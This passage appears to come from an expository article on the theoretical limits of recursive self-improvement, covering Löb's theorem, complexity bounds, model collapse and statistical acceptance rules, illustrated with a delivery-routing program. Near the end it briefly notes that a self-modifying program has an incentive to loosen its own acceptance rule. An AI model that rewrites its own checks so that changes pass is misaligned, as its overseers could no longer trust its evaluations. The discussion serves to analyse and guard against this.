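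Testing can't provide certainty about inputs nobody tried. If a rewrite succeeds on 300 randomly chosen inputs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such inputs (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Yampolskiy worries that faults too small to detect will accumulate over many rounds until they break the program or its ability to evaluate later versions. Even a Gödel machine's proof can't provide certainty about future deliveries, because it has to assume how the traffic will behave.

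### Löb's theorem: trusting a successor with the same logic

A program that requires proof before it rewrites itself has another problem when the new version will also rewrite itself. Let T be a system of axioms and rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine to build a statement S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".

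1. Suppose T proves S. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves S. Together with S, that gives P. So if T proves S, then T proves P.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
3. But that statement is S. So T proves S, and by step 1, T proves P.

If a formal system could prove in general that whatever it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

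Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles," according to the LessWrong entry *tiling agents*, when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. To trust these successors, an agent that reasons by proof must prove that their conclusions will be true.

Suppose the delivery program makes a change only if T proves that the change is safe, and it could be replaced by a faster version that follows the same rule with the same T. The old version can prove that the new one will make a change only if T proves the change safe. To conclude that the change is safe, the old version also needs to prove that if T proves the change safe, the change is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular change only if T already proves that change safe. The old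 version would therefore have to check every future decision of the new one in advance, which would leave little reason to hand those decisions over.

One way around this is to give the old version an extra axiom that T is reliable, so it can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can trust only a version with a still weaker system. A program that starts with ten such axioms can trust a chain of ten successors, each able to prove less than the one before.

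The obstacle also arises only if an agent requires proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would in fact trust their successors, but the paper sketches some first results to that effect for agents that maximise expected utility. Löb's theorem is therefore a serious difficulty for something like the Gödel machine, but it hardly matters for a coding agent, which judges its next version by test scores. No theorem prevents an agent from using those scores, though they can be misleading.

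### A closed program gains almost no information

The arguments from information concern a program that takes in nothing from outside. Their measure of how much information a program contains is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints them usually has to list them.

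Now suppose that version 1 of a program writes version 2, version 2 writes version 3, and so on, with no input and no random numbers. Anyone can reproduce version n from the text of version 1 and the number n, by running each version until it has written the next and stopping at the nth. Therefore

complexity of version n ≤ length of version 1 + bits needed to write n + a constant

The constant is the length of the short program that runs and counts the rounds. Writing the number one million takes 20 binary digits, plus about 8 more bits to mark where the number ends. So after a million rounds, the limit has risen by less than 30 bits, and doubling the number of rounds adds only about one more. The text of version n may be enormous, but it can be generated from a short description.

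Thirty bits are too few to store the Saturday table, which has 24 hourly speeds at 7 bits each, or 168 bits in total. (The true figure is lower because real speeds are partly predictable from one another.) There are 2¹⁶⁸ possible tables, and a closed program goes through at most a million versions in a million rounds. Unless version 1 already contained information about which table is right, the program would almost certainly never produce that table, and would have no way to identify it as correct if it did.

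*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) includes this argument among those against recursive self-improvement (RSI), stating that a machine can't output another of greater algorithmic complexity. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, circulated a more careful version a few months later. As Yampolskiy reports it, Mahoney required each version of the program to write the next, and the next to score higher on a fixed goal in a given running time. He then proved that the complexity of version n is at most of the order of log n, as in the derivation above.

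Mahoney's result still allows self-improvement. He announced the draft together with a program, which he called "rather trivial", that met his definition, and in *The Future of AI* (2025) he still reports that very simple programs can recursively improve themselves. The program's scores can keep rising without end, but the amount of information it contains stays nearly constant.

Mahoney revised his definition of self-improvement within a week. In the mailing-list exchange *A model of RSI* (2008), a correspondent named Denis objected that a program's code is just more data, so rewriting itself gives a program no special power. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that under his definitions a self-improving program was no different from any program with a goal. He proposed instead that recursive self-improvement must not use outside information that was unavailable at the start. He named machine learning,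 evolution and education as processes this rules out. The new definition also excludes the delivery program, which reads new scanner records every day, so the logarithmic limit does not apply to it.

For facts about the world there is an even tighter limit, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the traffic speeds in the town, Y the program's first version and Z any later version computed from Y alone. Then

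I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. However long it computes, a closed program can't end up with more information about the town than it began with. Random numbers don't help, because they have nothing to do with the town. ELITE's gains without task scores don't break this limit, because its starting version included a language model trained on human experience.

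### Skill can grow when information doesn't

A closed program can become more capable even though it gains no information. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. After some hours of playing against itself, it was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program that no human could beat.

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. A short program could find it by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. AlphaZero used computing time in training to learn a good approximation that works in seconds. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, training added almost no information about chess, because the rules, the training program and its random numbers are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, and the random numbers contain no information about chess.

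*Complexity and Intelligence* gives a more extreme example of this. A few hundred bits might specify the physics of a simulated universe in which life evolves, builds a civilisation and does mathematics for trillions of years. Everything in that universe has the complexity of those few hundred bits, yet the civilisation would be far better at mathematics than the person who wrote them. Conversely, a program that copies random bits into its memory becomes much more complex without learning anything. The essay accepts that closed systems have a limit, because even such a civilisation could not solve some mathematical problems, but that limit is far from anything a coding agent will meet.

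Yampolskiy offers a different argument, a proof by contradiction that a program can't rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't already solve. If it could, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. The proof works only if "can solve" includes whatever any future version of the program could solve. *Complexity and Intelligence* dismisses this kind of reasoning, comparing it to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. If the new version draws on outside data, the old version didn't contain the solution even under that broad definition.

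This limit applies only to repairs that depend on facts outside the code, such as a street market closing two bridges. A closed program can still make its code faster, or find a bug that makes two parts of the code contradict each other, because the code already determines the answer.

### How much a test result can contribute

An agent gains information from outside data only as fast as the data arrive. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, so 800 results provide at most 800 bits, and usually fewer. If an agent passes 90 per cent of its tests, the results are easier to predict and provide 0.47 bits each on average, or about 375 bits in total. Results provide the most information when the agent passes about half its tests.

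English text contains very roughly one bit per character, so an error log of 10,000 characters could hold more information than all 800 verdicts. Much of the log is no use to the program, however. The agent wrote part of it, and that part reveals nothing new about the outside world. The useful part is what the tools returned, such as an error message that identifies the line where the code stopped.

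The extra detail also makes overfitting easier. But even a program that receives only 800 pass/fail verdicts can adapt to those tasks in up to 2⁸⁰⁰ ways, which is more than enough to memorise them all.

### Training on one's own output

A language model can write unlimited text and train its successor on it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this can't be a method of improvement by itself. If the successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training makes it a copy of its predecessor. Errors in training would make it different, but nothing in the process makes those differences improvements.

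In practice the difference is usually a loss. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's examples concern floods, and its successor trains on 100 examples drawn at random from the full set. The chance that none of the 100 concerns floods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and the successor copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, floods disappear from its output permanently, because every later model trains on text without them. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a fall in the entropy, or variety, of the training text, and points out that it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

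Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to show what outside data contribute. In round k, the training text is a mixture, with a share αₖ from the outside world and the rest from the current model. If each successor reproduces its mixture exactly, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the world by 1 − αₖ. What is left after n rounds is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

of the original gap. The table applies this to four ways of setting the share.

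| Share of outside data in round k | Share in round 100 | Gap left after 100 rounds | Gap left eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1% | 1% | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1)² | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |

The share of outside data may shrink toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough for the corrections to add up without limit, as in the third row. Zenil and colleagues thus correct the claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum, which they call too strong. In the fourth row, the share shrinks too fast, and half the original gap remains for good.

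These results assume that the successor only imitates, and that nobody checks the text, discards the bad examples or rewards the good ones. The argument no longer applies once an independent check selects the examples. Zenil and colleagues accept proof checkers, experiments and measured performance as such checks. They claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and a technological singularity "are not near" without symbolic model synthesis, but they define that term broadly enough to include any system that builds explicit programs or theories and tests them. A coding agent that runs its rewrites against a test suite seems to meet that definition. They also distinguish autonomy from isolation, because a machine could read instruments and run experiments without human help and still be open to correction.

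Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appears to reach the opposite conclusion in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if the feedback it receives is informative and matches what an outside observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing resources.

The two disagree mainly about what "closed" means. Schaul calls a system closed if it receives nothing from outside once it has started, even if it contains a source of feedback from the beginning, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed to the extent that the model also produces its own feedback, so a loop with a proof checker is partly open. AlphaZero fits both accounts. It met Schaul's conditions because the rules of chess determine who has won, and it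 wasn't merely imitating itself.

Schaul's feedback condition is hard to meet outside games and mathematics. A closed delivery program could not check its Saturday predictions unless the courier company had already built the Saturday speeds into it. Without real feedback, a system may only become more consistent with itself. Chen and colleagues cite an example from literary translation, covering nine language models and seven language pairs. When the models revised translations, the text became more fluent and closer to their own usual style, but its faithfulness to the original improved by less and not as consistently.

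Some agents that edit their own scaffolds and test the changes kept improving for dozens of rounds, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* goes too far in treating it as settled that self-improvement "consistently saturates" and remains superficial. The claim does fit models that revise text without outside help.

### Why a program can outgrow its evidence

Testing against outside data has a statistical limit, because a program with enough freedom can fit any finite set of records. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when a program that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from examples. It distinguishes five kinds of change.

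| Kind of change | What the program alters | Example in the delivery program |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns from data | Update the speeds weekly instead of monthly |
| Representational | Which predictions it can express | Add a speed table for every day |
| Architectural | How its parts connect | Send long trips to a second predictor |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Move to a computer with more memory |
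| Metacognitive | How it chooses and approves rewrites | Demand a larger gain before accepting |

All five matter because they can change the set of predictors the program might end up with. A new speed table enlarges that set, and a stricter acceptance rule can shrink it. A different update schedule or a faster computer usually doesn't change it, but moving to a machine with a small fixed memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

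The relevant measure of the set's size is its capacity, or VC dimension. For predictors that answer yes or no, this is the largest number of cases on which the set contains every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the rule is "the trip will be late if it is longer than c kilometres". The program can get either answer for any single trip by changing c. But no value of c gives "late" for the shorter of two trips and "on time" for the longer one, so the capacity is 1. If the program may use a polynomial in the distance, with powers up to d, the capacity is d + 1. If it may store a separate answer for every trip, the capacity has no limit.

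If a program can learn any pattern of answers, no number of records is enough for it to learn well in every possible town. Suppose a town has 400 equally common trips, and one coin toss per trip fixes whether that trip is always late or always punctual. The program sees 200 records, which cover at most 200 of the trips. It can only guess the others, so on average it is wrong at least 25 per cent of the time, even though one of the patterns it could have learned has no mistakes. With 2 million records, the same argument applies to a town with 4 million trips.

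The standard guarantee in learning theory is that, whatever the source of the data, a known number of examples is enough to get close to the best reachable predictor with high probability. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-improving program keeps this guarantee if and only if the capacity of everything it can reach stays below some fixed number.

They warn against checking the versions one at a time. A version that gives one fixed answer for each trip has a capacity of zero, but if the program may rewrite itself into any such version, the whole set contains every pattern of answers and its capacity is unlimited. A self-improving program can reach unlimited capacity by steps that each look sensible. In one of their examples, the learner raises the highest power in its polynomial by one whenever that increases its utility, and the power can keep rising without limit.

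### The two-part acceptance rule

Their remedy is an acceptance rule with two gates. Before looking at a separate validation set, someone fixes a family of predictors with a capacity of at most K. A rewrite then has to pass both gates:

- Its error on the validation set must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- Everything it can express must lie within the fixed family.

Here τ is the smallest real gain worth having, and ε is the most by which any predictor in the family is likely to differ from its true error on a validation set of n examples. It is of the order of

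ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. The first gate includes ε twice because the old version may have been unlucky by that much and the new one lucky by that much. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then truly lowers the error by at least τ. This also limits how many rewrites the program can accept. If the error starts at 40 per cent, the best predictor in the family has 10 per cent, and τ is 5 points, there can be at most six.

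The second gate allows the program to reuse the validation set. The margin ε covers the entire family at once, so the program can use earlier results in any way to choose its next rewrite, provided that nobody adjusts the family or the margins after seeing those results.

The rule is very hard to meet on benchmarks of today's size. If the unstated constant in the formula is 1, then with 500 tasks, a capacity of only 10 and a 5 per cent risk, ε is 16 points. A rewrite would have to raise the score by more than twice that, or 32 points, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points over its entire run on SWE-bench.

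A capacity of 10 is also far too low for a program that edits code. One simple way to limit the capacity is to limit the length of the code, because the number of programs of a given length is finite. For a scaffold of up to 100 kilobytes, the formula that gave a margin for 80 fixed versions would require about 110 million tasks to guarantee every score to within 5 points. Every real computer has finite storage, so the infinite capacity in the theorem never occurs. The practical problem is that the capacity, though finite, is far too large for the available data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the search for usable measures of capacity an open problem.

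They also concede that worst-case theory is often too pessimistic. Large neural networks predict well with far less data than the theory requires, probably because real data have helpful regularities, such as similar traffic on neighbouring streets. They claim that a program that ignores capacity has no general guarantee of doing well, though it still may.

Under metacognitive change, the acceptance rule is part of the program, so the program can rewrite it. A program that gains by accepting more rewrites has an incentive to loosen that rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore require either that the rule be fixed and enforced from outside, or that any change to it preserve the cap. The second option needs another rule to check the change, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. The easiest solution is to keep the rule where the program cannot change it, which is also how to protect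 an evaluator.

### Independent data in a changing world

The guarantees assume that the records are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. This is roughly true when people draw tasks at random from a large pool and set some aside before the program starts. Even then, the language model may have seen the tasks in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, in which case the validation set is not independent of the program.

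Real records are also related to one another. For example, the same snow affects all twenty deliveries on a snowy afternoon. Suppose 200 records come from ten days, with 20 a day, and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides 200 by 1 + 19 × 0.2, which gives the equivalent of about 42 independent records. A program that treated all 200 as independent would set its margin at less than half the proper size. Coding tasks from the same project, such as the many Django tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test, can be similarly related.

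A self-improving program may also change the source of its own data. If it predicts longer Saturday trips, a dispatcher may send the vans out earlier, before the market opens, and the recorded times will fall because of the prediction. If the program chooses which deliveries to measure, the measured deliveries no longer represent the rest. Wang, Dorchen and Jin list statistical tools for such cases, including reusable holdouts, corrections for shifting data, and methods for observations that depend on earlier ones. They present their theorems as a baseline and make no promises about deployed systems. Each tool needs its own assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the source changes.

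The negative half of the theorem still holds when the source can change. If no number of independent records from an unchanging source is enough for a program of unlimited capacity, the task can't get easier when changing sources are also possible. The positive half, that every accepted rewrite is a true improvement, holds only as long as the source stays the same. If the street market moves, the Saturday table becomes wrong however easily it passed both gates, and the program can find that out only from new records.
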